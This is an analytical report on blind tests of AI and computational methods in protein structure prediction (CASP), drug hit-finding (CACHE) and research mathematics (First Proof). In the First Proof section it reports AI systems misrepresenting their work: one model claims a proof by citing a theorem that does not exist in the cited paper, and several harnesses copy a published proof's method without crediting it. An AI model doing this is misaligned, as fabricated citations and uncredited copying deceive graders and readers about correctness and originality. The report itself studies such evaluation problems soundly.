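Suppose a protein has 200 amino acids, and the program can bring 80 of them within 1 ångström, 120 within 2, 160 within 4 and all 200 within 8. The percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, which average to a score of 70. Chen explains in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* that a score in the 20s or 30s means the prediction looks nothing like the real structure.

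The score can mislead if a protein has two parts joined by a flexible hinge. A prediction that gets both parts right but the angle between them wrong might score only about 50, because the scoring program can lay only one part over the measured structure at a time. Assessors can avoid this by scoring the parts separately.

### Blind targets can still be easy

Proteins that share an ancestor usually keep similar shapes, even after their sequences have diverged. If the archive contains a relative of the target, a program can use the relative's structure as a template. CASP's assessors therefore used to judge targets with and without templates separately. A high score on a target with a close template shows that a program can find and adjust a known structure, which is less impressive than predicting an unfamiliar one.

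In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately protein structures could be predicted by copying alone. Calpha is a language model connected to a program that generates protein structures. For comparison, the researchers also used the nearest structure in the training data as the prediction for each protein. They scored both methods with TM-score, another measure of similarity, on which a perfect match scores 1 and random shapes scored about 0.14.

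| Test set | Share with a detected relative in the training pool | Copying the nearest structure | Calpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 protein chains released in early 2025 | 92% | 0.844 | 0.900 |
| 155 protein domains from CASP16 | 55% | 0.469 | 0.635 |

The 200 chains were newly released, yet a program that could only copy would have scored 0.844 on them, so Calpha's 0.900 is weak evidence that it can predict unfamiliar structures. Its lead over copying was about three times as large on the CASP16 domains, which are parts of proteins that fold on their own. Calpha's scores are not blind results, because both sets of structures were public by the time of the study. In protein structure prediction, an evaluator can measure how well a system that can only retrieve would do on a test, which nobody knows in most fields.

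### AlphaFold in 2018 and 2020

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018. Its program, AlphaFold, predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids and then searched for a shape that fitted those distances. It came first on the hardest targets, which had little or no template, by a clear but modest margin. In 2020 a redesigned system, AlphaFold 2, won by a much larger margin.

| Round | Measure | AlphaFold | Next best group |
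|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Median GDT_TS on the 43 hardest domains | 58.9 | 52.5 |
| 2018 | Hardest domains predicted with high accuracy (TM-score of at least 0.7) | 24 | 14 |
| 2020 | Median error in the position of the protein's backbone, in ångströms | 0.96 | 2.8 |

AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS was 92.4 over all targets and 87 over the hardest ones. It beat every other group on all but two of the difficult targets.

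AlphaFold 2 was trained on the Protein Data Bank, so critics could have dismissed its CASP scores as memorisation if the structures had already been published. Even though the test was blind, AlphaFold 2's lead was so large that the organisers wondered whether DeepMind had cheated.

One of the assessors, Andrei Lupas, had a protein that could help settle the question. It came from the membrane of an archaeon, a single-celled organism, and his laboratory had tried for about ten years to work out its structure from X-ray data. X-ray detectors record the strength of the scattered waves but not their phase, which is how their peaks line up. Crystallographers need both strength and phase to reconstruct a molecule, and an accurate enough model can supply approximate phases. Using AlphaFold 2's prediction as the model, the laboratory solved the structure in about half an hour.

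Nobody could have leaked this structure to DeepMind, because nobody had it, and a badly wrong model would probably not have helped to interpret the X-ray data. The organisers gave laboratories AlphaFold 2's models for seven unsolved targets in all, and the models helped to solve four. A later analysis found that other groups' models would also have worked in some cases. The solved structures are therefore stronger evidence that DeepMind had not cheated than that its models were much better than other groups'.

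In 2020 John Moult, one of CASP's founders, called the problem of predicting protein structures "largely solved", according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*. AlphaFold has since produced more than 200 million predictions. Laboratories have checked only a small fraction of them by experiment, so biologists' trust in the rest depends heavily on blind tests like CASP.

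### Complexes and the plateau

*Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023) explains that the assessors stopped separating targets with templates from those without in 2022 because AlphaFold 2 had done so well on both. DeepMind did not enter that year, but most of the best groups used AlphaFold 2 in some way. The largest gains were in complexes, in which two or more protein chains bind together. Assessors use an F1 score to measure how accurately a prediction identifies the contacts between the chains. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute the "huge increase" in this score to AlphaFold's methods. Other groups achieved this increase, so AlphaFold's success did not depend on DeepMind's staff running the program.

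Progress then slowed. In CASP16, no group or new program improved accuracy for single proteins by much, even though DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 during the round. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that entrants got the overall fold of every target right. For most single proteins, the remaining disagreement between predictions and experiments is probably as small as experimental uncertainty allows. Some of the errors are in the experimental structures, and an assessor used the predictions to suggest improvements to three of them. A test cannot reliably rank methods whose errors are smaller than those in its ground truth.

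Predictions of protein complexes still had room for improvement. The median contact score was about 0.8 out of 1, and the small gain since 2022 may be due to easier targets. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the targets were very difficult, and that each group predicted only about a quarter of these correctly. Many of the difficult targets were antibodies bound to the molecules they recognise. An antibody and the molecule it recognises have no shared evolutionary history, so programs cannot look for parts of the two that tend to mutate together.

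Earlier rounds also made complexes easier to predict than they are in ordinary research, because the organisers told entrants how many copies of each chain a complex contained. A biologist may not know this. In 2024 the organisers withheld the numbers at first. For about 70% of the targets, many groups still got them right, usually by inferring them from related complexes.

The most favourable CASP figures take the best prediction any group made for each target, but a biologist has to choose a program before knowing which will be right. In CASP16 the best single entrant for proteins, an automated server from the Yang group, scored slightly below this combined result. For much of CASP's history, groups that used human judgement beat the servers, so a server's win is better evidence of what the software can do unaided.

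CASP16 also tested predictions of how drug-like molecules bind to proteins, using unpublished data from two drug companies. AlphaFold 3, which the organisers ran as a control, comfortably beat every entrant, with a median error of just over 1 ångström. But the proteins were well-known drug targets and the archive already held similar complexes, which matters because accuracy falls on unfamiliar complexes. Predictions of how strongly the molecules bind were poor. They reached a Kendall's tau of 0.42, which means they put about 71% of pairs of molecules in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving entrants the measured structures did not improve these predictions.

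Many proteins switch between several shapes, and these were harder still to predict. Of ten such targets, the assessors counted five as partial successes, and only one of the five included an accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape. The assessors also found it hard to tell whether the best predictions had drawn on similar shapes in the archive. Entrants in a blind test can still adapt a related structure, even though they can't copy the target's own.

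### RNA and the risk of leakage

RNA molecules also fold into shapes that affect what they do, and CASP16 included 42 RNA targets. The best deep learning methods did no better than traditional ones, and almost all predictions were poor when no related structure was available. These results contradict some developers' claims that deep learning has solved RNA structure prediction. According to CASP, a later contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, had similar results.

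The programs reproduced most of the standard base pairs, which form RNA's double helices, but very few of the unusual pairs that help hold the rest of the molecule in shape. In one target, the closest prediction contained none of the six unusual pairs in the real structure and added one that was not there. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is a lack of training data. In 2024 the archive released only 116 structures of RNA alone.

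Exposing failures like this is a large part of CASP's value. Moult told Chen that, without clear evidence that certain popular ideas were "duds", researchers would have pursued them for years.

A separate project, RNA-Puzzles, has set blind RNA problems for more than a decade. In their 2026 talk *RNA-Puzzles in the AI era*, Miao and Westhof warned that data leakage is now "a real AI-era risk". They want to separate structures that resemble a model's training data from those unlike anything in it, and to check for leakage both before and after releasing a target. For example, an organiser could search the archive for close relatives of each target before releasing it, and publish the results with the scores.

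They also object that the project's scoreboard mixes automated servers, which have 48 hours, with human experts, who have three to four weeks. The ranking therefore does not show how much of a good prediction came from the program.

Comparing a prediction with the best template can show what a program added. In one example, Boltz-2's prediction was 2.4 ångströms from the true structure, while a known structure that could have served as the template was 4.2 ångströms away, so Boltz-2 may have used that structure but did not simply copy it.

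### What is known about CASP17

The organisers of CASP17, the 2026 round, focused on the areas where deep learning had done worst: immune complexes, RNA and DNA, drug-like molecules, molecules that take several shapes, and difficult proteins, such as very large ones. As a rule of thumb, they considered a structure probably too easy for CASP if AlphaFold 3 could produce a high-quality model of it.

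This selection makes it harder to compare CASP17 with earlier rounds. Average scores could fall because the targets are harder, even if the programs have improved. The selection also puts AlphaFold 3 at a disadvantage. If two programs are equally good but fail on different proteins, testing them on the proteins where one fails will make the other look better.

By mid-season, 269 groups had registered, 74 of them automated servers, according to CASP's running totals. The organisers had released 31 protein targets, 35 RNA targets and five that combined proteins with RNA or DNA. They planned to publish the assessment results online the day before the conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026.

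Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins, immune complexes and protein complexes overall. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs, collects their candidate structures and selects the best. The information came from the supercomputer centre, a partner in the winning team. The article gives rankings without scores, so it does not show whether anyone has made real progress on immune complexes, because a group can come first in a category where everyone does badly. The assessors' detailed papers will probably take longer, since the overview of CASP16 came out about a year after that round.

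### What a blind test costs

Determining a single protein structure can take years of laboratory work, but CASP gets its ground truth at almost no cost because the laboratories that provide targets do that work for their own reasons. CASP therefore has to accept whatever targets they have. CAPRI, a partner contest on protein complexes, told its 2026 entrants that it did not know how many targets there would be or of what type, because laboratories were submitting them "piecemeal" throughout the season. Over its first 16 rounds, CASP obtained about 1,300 targets.

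Small sample sizes matter most in the difficult categories. In CASP16, the most successful group on antibody complexes did poorly on three of eight targets. Even if those eight were a random sample, a success rate of five in eight would be consistent with a true rate from about 24% to 91%. Each target can also serve as a blind test only once. The CASP16 structures were already public when Zheng and colleagues used them to test coding agents.

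The organisers also need money. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, a record of the US government grant that supported the contest, lists $638,990 for the 2024 fiscal year and an end date of 31 May 2025. Google DeepMind, whose methods CASP assesses, then replaced part of that funding. A sponsor would struggle to change the scores, because outside laboratories supply the answers and the predictions and numerical results are public. A sponsor could more easily influence which kinds of target the organisers choose, but there is no sign of that in CASP17, which sought out the structures that DeepMind's program could not predict.

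Protein structure prediction was also unusually well suited to AI and to this kind of test. Sosnick (2023) lists three features that made it attractive to DeepMind: a huge number of possible answers to search, more than 100,000 known structures to learn from, and an easy way to measure success. RNA structure prediction has a similarly huge number of possible answers and an easy measure of success, but far fewer known structures. Many scientific questions also lack an easy measure of success. For example, Kosmos's explanation of why cooling protects a mouse's brain cannot be scored from 0 to 100 against a measured answer.

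## What have the blind drug-discovery tests of CACHE shown?

A drug project aimed at a particular protein often begins with hit-finding, the search for a first small molecule that binds to it. Chemists then spend years altering this hit to make it stronger and safer. The Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments (CACHE), a contest run by the Canadian non-profit Conscience, tests how well research teams can find hits by computer.

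When entrants submit molecules to CACHE, nobody knows which will bind, whereas in CASP a laboratory has usually solved the structure already. The CACHE organisers buy the molecules and test them. No answer can leak beforehand, and a confirmed hit is usually a discovery, though it may closely resemble a known molecule.

Entrants choose mainly from Enamine REAL, a catalogue of molecules that a supplier can make to order. It listed 36 billion molecules at the time of the first challenge, and the laboratory tested about 2,000. CACHE can therefore measure how many of a team's chosen molecules bind, but not how many binding molecules the team missed.

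### How the two rounds work

Li, Ackloo and colleagues describe the procedure in *CACHE Challenge #1*. Applicants review one another's proposed methods anonymously, and the organisers invite the best 25, a limit set by the cost of the experiments. Each team has two months to choose up to 100 compounds. After the laboratory tests these, teams with a promising compound choose up to 50 closely related compounds for a second round.

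In the main test of the first challenge, researchers fixed the protein to a chip, passed a solution of the compound over it and measured how much stuck. Repeating this at several concentrations gives the dissociation constant, K_D, which is the concentration at which half of the protein molecules have a compound attached. A lower K_D means tighter binding. The threshold for the second round was a K_D of 150 micromolar, which is very weak binding, since many finished drugs bind more than a thousand times as tightly.

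Weak binding is easy to confuse with an artefact. At the high concentrations needed to detect it, compounds often clump together or stick to any protein. The laboratory looked for clumps by scattering light off the solution, tested the compounds on an unrelated protein, and checked for binding with other methods. The organisers still let doubtful compounds through the first round to avoid rejecting a good computational method because of one problematic molecule.

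The second round was stricter because it tested close relatives of the compounds, some of which should also bind if the original compound really fits the protein. In the first challenge, 73 compounds reached this stage, and the teams chose 714 relatives of 42 of them. Only 19 of the 42 had a relative that met the 150-micromolar threshold, and the organisers considered that a second method had convincingly confirmed seven families of compounds.

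Letting doubtful compounds through saved at least one of the seven. A compound chosen by a University of Pittsburgh team had a K_D of 123 micromolar and showed signs of clumping. A related compound containing fluorine dissolved properly and bound about twice as tightly.

The fluorine also helped because one confirmation method detected only compounds that contain it, so teams whose compounds had no fluorine had fewer ways to confirm a hit. Li and colleagues therefore treat the results as evidence that some methods work, not that the others fail.

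### Results of the first five challenges

The table combines CACHE's published results for the first, second, fourth and fifth challenges with results for the third from *CACHE Challenge #3* (Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues, 2026). Percentages are shares of the compounds tested in the first round.

| Challenge and target | Teams | Compounds tested | Sent to round two | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
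| #1: LRRK2 | 23 | 1,955 | 73 (3.7%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| #2: Nsp13 | 23 | 1,957 | 46 (2.4%) | About 14 (0.7%) |
| #3: Nsp3 | 23 | 1,739 | 28 (1.6%) | 31 (1.8%) |
| #4: CBLB | 23 | 1,688 | 10 (0.6%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| #5: MCHR1 | 24 | 1,455 | 44 (3.0%) | 16 (1.1%) |

The standard for "confirmed" varies between challenges, so the last column can't be used to rank them by difficulty. The figure for #1 counts families that passed a test by a second method. For #3, it counts every first-round compound with measurable binding, including three that the laboratory identified only after seeing them attached to the protein in crystals, too late for the second round. For #5, it counts first-round compounds with at least one reasonably potent relative.

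LRRK2 is a protein linked to Parkinson's disease. Nobody had reported a molecule that binds to the part of it used in the challenge, so all seven confirmed families were new. They bound weakly, with K_D values from 18 to 140 micromolar. The laboratory could crystallise the protein with only one of the hits, and found the molecule between two copies of the protein instead of in the central cavity, where the team had predicted it would bind. When the researchers altered the protein to block that spot between the copies, the compound bound just as well, so the crystal probably does not show where it binds in solution. The team picked a molecule that binds, but nobody has confirmed the team's prediction of how it binds.

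Nsp13 is an enzyme that coronaviruses need to copy themselves. Entrants could use structures showing small chemical fragments attached to it. CACHE knew of no earlier drug-like molecule with measured binding to the enzyme. The teams found more than a dozen families of such molecules.

CBLB, a target for cancer drugs, was the hardest test. Researchers had already reported more than 800 molecules that bind to it, all chemically related, and CACHE asked for molecules unlike them. Of the two clear hits, one resembled compounds in earlier patents and the other, from the Korea Institute of Science and Technology, was new. Mahale (2026), in *Issue #047* of a chemistry newsletter, gives the hit rate as 0.06%, which matches counting only the new hit. Counting both gives 0.12%.

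MCHR1 is a receptor associated with obesity and sleep. Entrants had more than 3,000 known binding molecules to learn from, but no measured structure of the protein or a close relative. Most built and used a computer model of the structure. Nine of the 24 teams found convincing hits, and the most potent came from a team at the company Pharmacelera that worked only from the known molecules.

No challenge after the fifth had finished by 18 August 2026, according to Conscience's *CACHE Challenge #5 reveals multiple paths to success against a hard-to-target GPCR* (2026). The sixth was in its second round of testing, suppliers were preparing compounds for the seventh, and predictions for the eighth were due in September.

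### New molecules with an old core

The third challenge shows how a blind test can still reward copying. Its target was a pocket in the coronavirus protein Nsp3 that normally holds the molecule ADP-ribose. The known molecules that bound reasonably well either mimicked adenine, the double ring in ADP-ribose, or contained an acid group that makes a poor starting point for a drug. The organisers asked for new chemical structures without the acid group.

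Herasymenko and colleagues measured novelty in two ways. The automatic measure breaks each molecule into small structural features and compares the lists. If one molecule has 30 features, another has 40 and they share 20, they have 50 different features between them, so their similarity is 20/50, or 0.4, and their Tanimoto distance is 0.6. Of the 1,739 compounds tested, 1,592 were more than 0.6 away from all 161 published molecules in the comparison. Three industry chemists also judged the confirmed hits, and each hit's novelty score was the number of chemists who considered it new.

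Over 85% of the proposed compounds were chemically novel, but 27 of the 28 that reached the second round contained a known core that imitates adenine. Only six of all the compounds tested were within a distance of 0.35 of a published molecule, so at least 21 of those 27 were fairly different from published molecules by this automatic measure, even though they shared that core.

Only four hits received any votes for novelty. Three had the old core with an unusual attachment. The fourth was the only one that all three chemists considered new, but the second round could not confirm this hit because the follow-up compounds were not close relatives of it. Conscience's summary of the challenge still lists "4 chemically novel molecules".

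One entrant's own paper, *Structure-based discovery of inhibitors of Mac1 domain of nonstructural protein-3 of SARS-CoV-2*, likewise reports "a novel chemical series". Herasymenko and colleagues call the original hit "mildly novel", because it adds an amide group to the familiar ring. The hit is well supported, as 12 of the 17 close relatives the team tested bound in the chip test.

The lack of new structures may be due to the protein as much as the methods. The pocket evolved to hold adenine, so few other shapes may fit it well. When the laboratory soaked protein crystals in the compounds, it did find some different molecules in the pocket, but they bound very weakly. Either the catalogue contains few good alternatives or the teams could not find them, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

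### Why benchmark scores look better

*Cache*, a paper by one team in the first challenge, compares the team's results with other ways of finding hits. It cites average hit rates of 6.7% to 7.6% for computer searches of very large catalogues, with individual results from 1% to 40%. It cites hit rates of 0.01% to 0.14% for laboratories that test large collections of physical compounds without such predictions.

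The team reports its own hit rate as 2.17%, or three hits from 138 compounds. One hit came from the first round, out of about 100 compounds. The other two came from the second round, when the team tested relatives of a compound that had already passed.

On these figures, most CACHE hit rates are higher than those of laboratory screening and lower than those of published computer searches. Neither comparison is exact, because laboratories use different thresholds and proteins differ in how easily molecules bind to them. Scientists are also more likely to publish a search that succeeded, whereas CACHE reports every compound it tests. The rate for CBLB, based on two confirmed hits, is no higher than the top of the range for laboratory screening. A fairer baseline would be a random sample from the same catalogue, tested in the same way as the entrants' choices.

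Retrospective benchmarks are even harder to compare. A typical one mixes molecules known to bind with others presumed not to, and tests whether a program ranks the known binders near the top. Suppose a benchmark has 100 binders and 5,000 other compounds, and a program selects half of the binders and 1% of the others. It selects 50 of each, so half of its choices are right.

Now suppose that the same program searches a catalogue of a million compounds in which one in 10,000 binds. It again selects 50 of the 100 binders, but also about 10,000 others, so only 0.5% of its choices bind. This happens because binders are rarer, even though the program's ability is unchanged and nothing leaked in the benchmark. A team can buy only the top 100 compounds, but a benchmark with 5,000 non-binders can't show how accurate a program is when it has to reject almost everything in a catalogue of billions.

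Memorisation can make the benchmark even less informative. *Issue #048* (Mahale, 2026) describes BALLROOM, a pair of benchmarks in which a program is given two molecules that bind to the same pocket, with potencies at least tenfold apart, and must predict which is more potent. None of the conventional programs tested did significantly better than a simple rule based on molecular weight. Boltz-2, a deep learning model, scored higher, but a program that looked up the most similar molecules in a public database did better still. A high score on BALLROOM could therefore come from memorising similar molecules, which would help much less with a protein like LRRK2, for which there were no similar molecules to memorise.

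### Has machine learning beaten older methods?

The older methods are mostly based on physics. A docking program, for example, fits a molecule into a model of the protein and estimates how strongly the two would bind. Most of the successful entries that used machine learning combined it with such programs.

One approach, Deep Docking, did well in the first and third challenges. It docks a small part of the catalogue, trains a neural network to predict the docking scores, and uses the network to screen the rest much faster than docking could. The best candidates then go through more careful physical calculations. The network's main advantage is its speed, but it also learns the docking program's mistakes because it is trained on that program's scores.

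The first and third challenges point in opposite directions on whether machine learning improves the choices:

| Challenge | Entries compared | Among the seven best |
|---|---|---|
| #1 | 12 with deep learning | 5 |
| #1 | 11 without deep learning | 2 |
| #3 | 17 with some machine learning | 3 |
| #3 | 6 without machine learning | 4 |

If the deep learning entries in the first challenge were no better than the others, they would still take at least five of the seven places by chance about 22% of the time. In the third challenge, the entries without machine learning would take at least four places by chance only about 5% of the time. That is still weak evidence against machine learning, because Herasymenko and colleagues chose the seven using several measures of success and say that other entries also did well.

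They conclude that machine learning "augments but does not consistently outperform physics-based methods". Conscience wrote in August 2026 that "no single breakthrough has yet emerged". All five challenges opened before 2024, so both statements describe fairly old software and do not show how well an AI research system from late 2026 would do.

Some entries also combined human design with software. In the second challenge, the highest-scoring compound came from Drugit, an online game in which volunteers build molecules inside a picture of the protein. A Drugit player also designed one of the better hits in the third challenge, with a K_D of about 10 micromolar. Some players may be experienced chemists, and specialised software checked the players' designs before submission.

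Expert judgement may also have mattered in the third challenge, where seven of the nine top teams said they inspected the computer's choices by eye before submitting them, compared with three of the other 14. Herasymenko and colleagues think the numbers are too small for a firm conclusion. Li and colleagues suggest that entrants could submit their software for the organisers to run, which would remove the human contribution.

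### What a handful of hits can show

Most differences between individual teams could be luck. A method that is right 1% of the time has a 37% chance of finding nothing in 100 compounds. In the fourth challenge, 13 of the 23 teams scored zero, but many of them may have had methods about as good as those of the teams that scored higher.

Luck does not fully explain the differences between teams, at least in the first round. Teams in the first challenge had between zero and 11 first-round hits each, with a median of two. If every team had submitted 85 compounds, each with a 3.7% chance of success, about one team should have had no hits, but five had none. There was also only about a 1% chance that any team would have 11 or more. But some of these early hits were artefacts, and if a team chose several similar molecules, they could all succeed or fail together.

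Success in several challenges is more convincing than success in one. Olexandr Isayev's group at Carnegie Mellon University was part of a team that shared the highest score in the first challenge, and it had the second-best compound in the fifth. Keunwan Park's group at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology found the only new CBLB hit and was among the nine successful teams on MCHR1. In the second challenge, however, its best compound had scored only 6.2, compared with 20.2 for the Drugit entry.

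CACHE also compares methods more directly by merging all the first-round compounds into one list and asking every team to predict which are active before it releases the results. The organisers discarded this exercise in the first and fourth challenges because too few hits were confirmed to give statistically meaningful scores. In the third, an entry based only on physics found significantly more of the hits than any other entry.

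In the fifth challenge, results on the merged list differed from those in the main contest. The table shows some of the 14 teams that have scores for both.

| Team | Best compound of its own | Score on the merged list |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacelera | 23.5 | 89.9 |
| Saarland University | 16.3 | 62.0 |
| Anonymous team 2141 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Anonymous team 2133 | 2.5 | 53.4 |
| Anonymous team 2146 | 0.0 | 48.4 |

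Pharmacelera came first on both measures, which is better evidence for its method than either result alone. But team 2146 found nothing in the catalogue and still did well on the merged list, while team 2141 had success in the catalogue but did poorly on the merged list. Among the teams that took part in the exercise, the six successful ones averaged 46 on the merged list and the eight others averaged 34.

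Part of this may be chance, but the tasks also differ. In the catalogue search, a program has to reject billions of molecules, and the team can test only a tiny fraction of what remains. Other teams have already selected the molecules in the merged list, and about 3% of them reached the second round, so a program could be good at sorting plausible candidates but poor at finding them in the catalogue.

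### A cheaper blind test with withheld data

Buying and testing new compounds is slow as well as expensive. The fifth challenge opened in December 2023, and Conscience announced the results 32 months later. A blind test can avoid the delay and expense if somebody has already made the measurements but not released them.

In 2025 the ASAP Discovery Consortium, which develops antiviral drugs, ran a blind test with the benchmarking platform Polaris and the OpenADMET project. Entrants received part of the consortium's data on potential coronavirus drugs and predicted measurements it had withheld. They predicted how strongly molecules inhibited an enzyme from each of two coronaviruses, how the molecules sat in the enzyme, and properties such as solubility that affect whether a molecule can work as a drug. CASP16 had used the same design with unpublished drug-company data.

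As in CASP, the organisers spend little to get the answers. Every entrant answers the same questions, so the organisers can compare methods on the full set of molecules and count the good ones that each program rejected. They also don't need to limit the number of teams to save on laboratory work.

However, a correct prediction rediscovers a result the drug project already had, for a molecule its team had already chosen to make. Chemists improving a drug typically make many variants of a few structures, so near-copies may inflate the scores, as they did with PDBbind. Organisers can check for this by entering a simple look-up program and reporting how far the other entries beat it, especially on the molecules least like the released ones.

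## Can AI be tested blind on research mathematics?

Mathematicians often prove a small result months before they publish the full paper, so they too have answers that a test organiser can withhold. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, used such results in three rounds of tests in 2026. A correct proof in these tests is a rediscovery, as a correct prediction usually is in CASP. Other tests can produce discoveries because they use problems that nobody has solved.

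### February: encrypted answers

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) wrote in *First Proof* that AI systems had become so good at searching the literature and rewording questions that evaluators could hardly separate these skills from problem-solving. They therefore chose ten questions from their own research that they had already solved, with answers they believed had never appeared online or in a talk. Each proof was about five pages or less. The organisers posted the encrypted answers, let anyone try the questions for about a week, and then released the decryption key.

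Some of the answers had leaked anyway. *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reports that a proof nearly identical to the ninth answer already existed, and that an archived copy of a contributor's website held a sketch of the first. In the organisers' own trials, AI models produced correct proofs only for the ninth and tenth questions, and they may have retrieved the ninth proof rather than worked it out. They failed on the first question despite the sketch.

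The organisers also had no way to check how much people had helped the AI. OpenAI worked on the questions for a week with unreleased models and "expert feedback" from mathematicians, and said that six of its ten solutions were probably correct. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six. Howlett quotes Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asking how anyone could separate the human contribution from the AI's in such cases.

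### June: the organisers run the systems

For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves, under rules described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its solutions, with no human interaction. Contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI system except through a service that kept no data. They also wrote down in advance what was new in their proof and how hard the problem was.

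The organisers first tried the candidate problems on several public models and dropped two. One reduced immediately to a published result, and for the other, a model found a paper that led quickly to the answer.

About 30 specialists graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Two or three referees read each solution and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or a reject. The first two ratings counted as passes, and seven of the ten problems received at least one pass.

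The best entrant was ProofCouncil, a harness from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich. A harness is software that calls AI models many times and checks their work. ProofCouncil passed six problems and missed a seventh because of errors on OpenAI's servers. Its main model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, passed five by itself. A harness from the University of California, Los Angeles also passed five, and a harness from Princeton passed one.

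No system made substantial progress on the fourth problem, about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed to prove the result by citing an equivalent theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem. A grader from another field might have mistaken the false citation for a successful literature search.

### An unpublished problem with a published method

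Richard Schwartz of Brown University contributed a problem based on his earlier work on Möbius bands, which are made by twisting a strip of paper and joining the ends. In 2025, Schwartz published a proof of a 1977 conjecture that the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. The new problem asked for the corresponding limit for bands made of flat triangles that may stretch in some directions and shrink in others.

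Schwartz wrote beforehand that a system would have to either invent its own proof or recognise that the 2025 paper was relevant and translate its arguments to the new setting. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating the paper's arguments. ProofCouncil's solution followed the paper line by line in places, reusing its terms and labels without citing it. The Los Angeles harness cited two older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited the paper only as background to the second half of its solution, although the first half was the part that followed the paper.

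A blind test can rule out copying the answer but not copying the method. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know it might need years. The three successes show that the systems could find or recall a relevant proof and adapt it correctly, which is a large part of ordinary mathematical work. They are poor evidence that the systems could have found the original idea. This was easy to see because Schwartz's advance statement named the paper to look for.

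ProofCouncil's solution to the fifth problem is better evidence of original work. The problem was whether a certain randomly disturbed equation can settle into more than one long-run pattern. The contributors took four to five weeks to prove that it cannot. ProofCouncil proved this in a different way and obtained a somewhat stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated its solution essentially flawless. It used published tools, but so did the contributors' proof.

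On the third problem, about weighted sums of random events, the systems had the opposite difficulty. The contributors' main idea was to connect the problem to a 1980s conjecture that already had partial results. None of the four systems made that connection, but ProofCouncil still passed by proving other cases, some apparently new.

Comparing what proofs cite can also help show whether AI systems follow human arguments. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that separate AI proofs resembled one another in their citations nearly twice as much as they resembled human proofs. This finding counts against the idea that the models mostly reproduce human proofs of the same statements. It also means that solutions to the same problem from several AI systems should not count as independent successes, especially if the systems run on the same model.

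### October: penalties and separate credit for sources

In June, the organisers told referees not to rate a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its citations were. An uncredited adaptation could therefore earn the same grade as an original proof. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) set out separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution (crediting earlier work).

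Wrong answers now also lost marks. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for a problem left blank, and that 0.5 or more counted as correct. If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, answering would raise a system's expected score only if the answer was more than 50% likely to be right.

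The table shows how many problems each of the two returning entrants solved, and what the attempts cost.

| System | June | Cost | October | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 10 | $3,186 | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model by itself | 5 of 10 | $117 | 7 of 10 | $36 |

In October, OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra, and ProofCouncil used it along with several other models. First Proof (2026) says in its press release that both entrants solved two more problems than before, apparently crediting ProofCouncil with the one it lost to server errors in June. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra but cost about 52 times as much.

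Another harness, MerLean, solved four problems. Siege, which Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, left five of the ten problems blank and solved three of the other five, a lower success rate than GPT-6 Astra's seven out of ten. Humanize, the only entrant built on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), cost about $2,000 and solved none. Referees judged the citation of earlier work adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

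Ten problems are too few to measure ability precisely. Suppose the problems were a random sample from a large pool, and ProofCouncil could solve a proportion *p* of that pool. The upper end of a 95% interval is the value of *p* at which a score of nine or less would have only a 2.5% chance:

1 − p^10 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.997

The lower end is the value at which a score of nine or more would have only a 2.5% chance:

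10p^9(1 − p) + p^10 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.555

ProofCouncil's score is therefore consistent with solving between about 55% and nearly 100% of such problems. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra gives 35% to 93%. ProofCouncil's lead could also be luck. Even if it solved everything GPT-6 Astra did and two more problems, chance alone would give it both of those problems one time in four if the two systems were equally good.

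The pool is also unusual because it contains only problems that a mathematician has already solved, with a proof of at most 12 pages. The limit in June was eight pages, so the two batches may differ in difficulty. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), written between the two batches, said that First Proof probably gave the most comprehensive picture for research mathematicians but was too new to extrapolate from meaningfully.

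Jiang and colleagues report that their own harness, Ansatz, also solved nine of the October problems, using GPT-6 Astra with no web access. If so, the system did not need to look up papers during the test, though it could still have memorized them in training. This result is weaker evidence than ProofCouncil's because a language model graded Ansatz by comparing its conclusions with the published answers, and no referee checked the proofs. Ansatz also needed extra time on one of the nine problems.

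Refereeing is the main limit on First Proof's size. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences quotes the organiser Mohammed Abouzaid on "how hard it is to check these solutions". Donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems the project tests, fund part of its work. The project publishes the solutions, referee reports and logs, so outsiders can check for favouritism. The next batch is due in January 2027.

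### Open problems with a computer as referee

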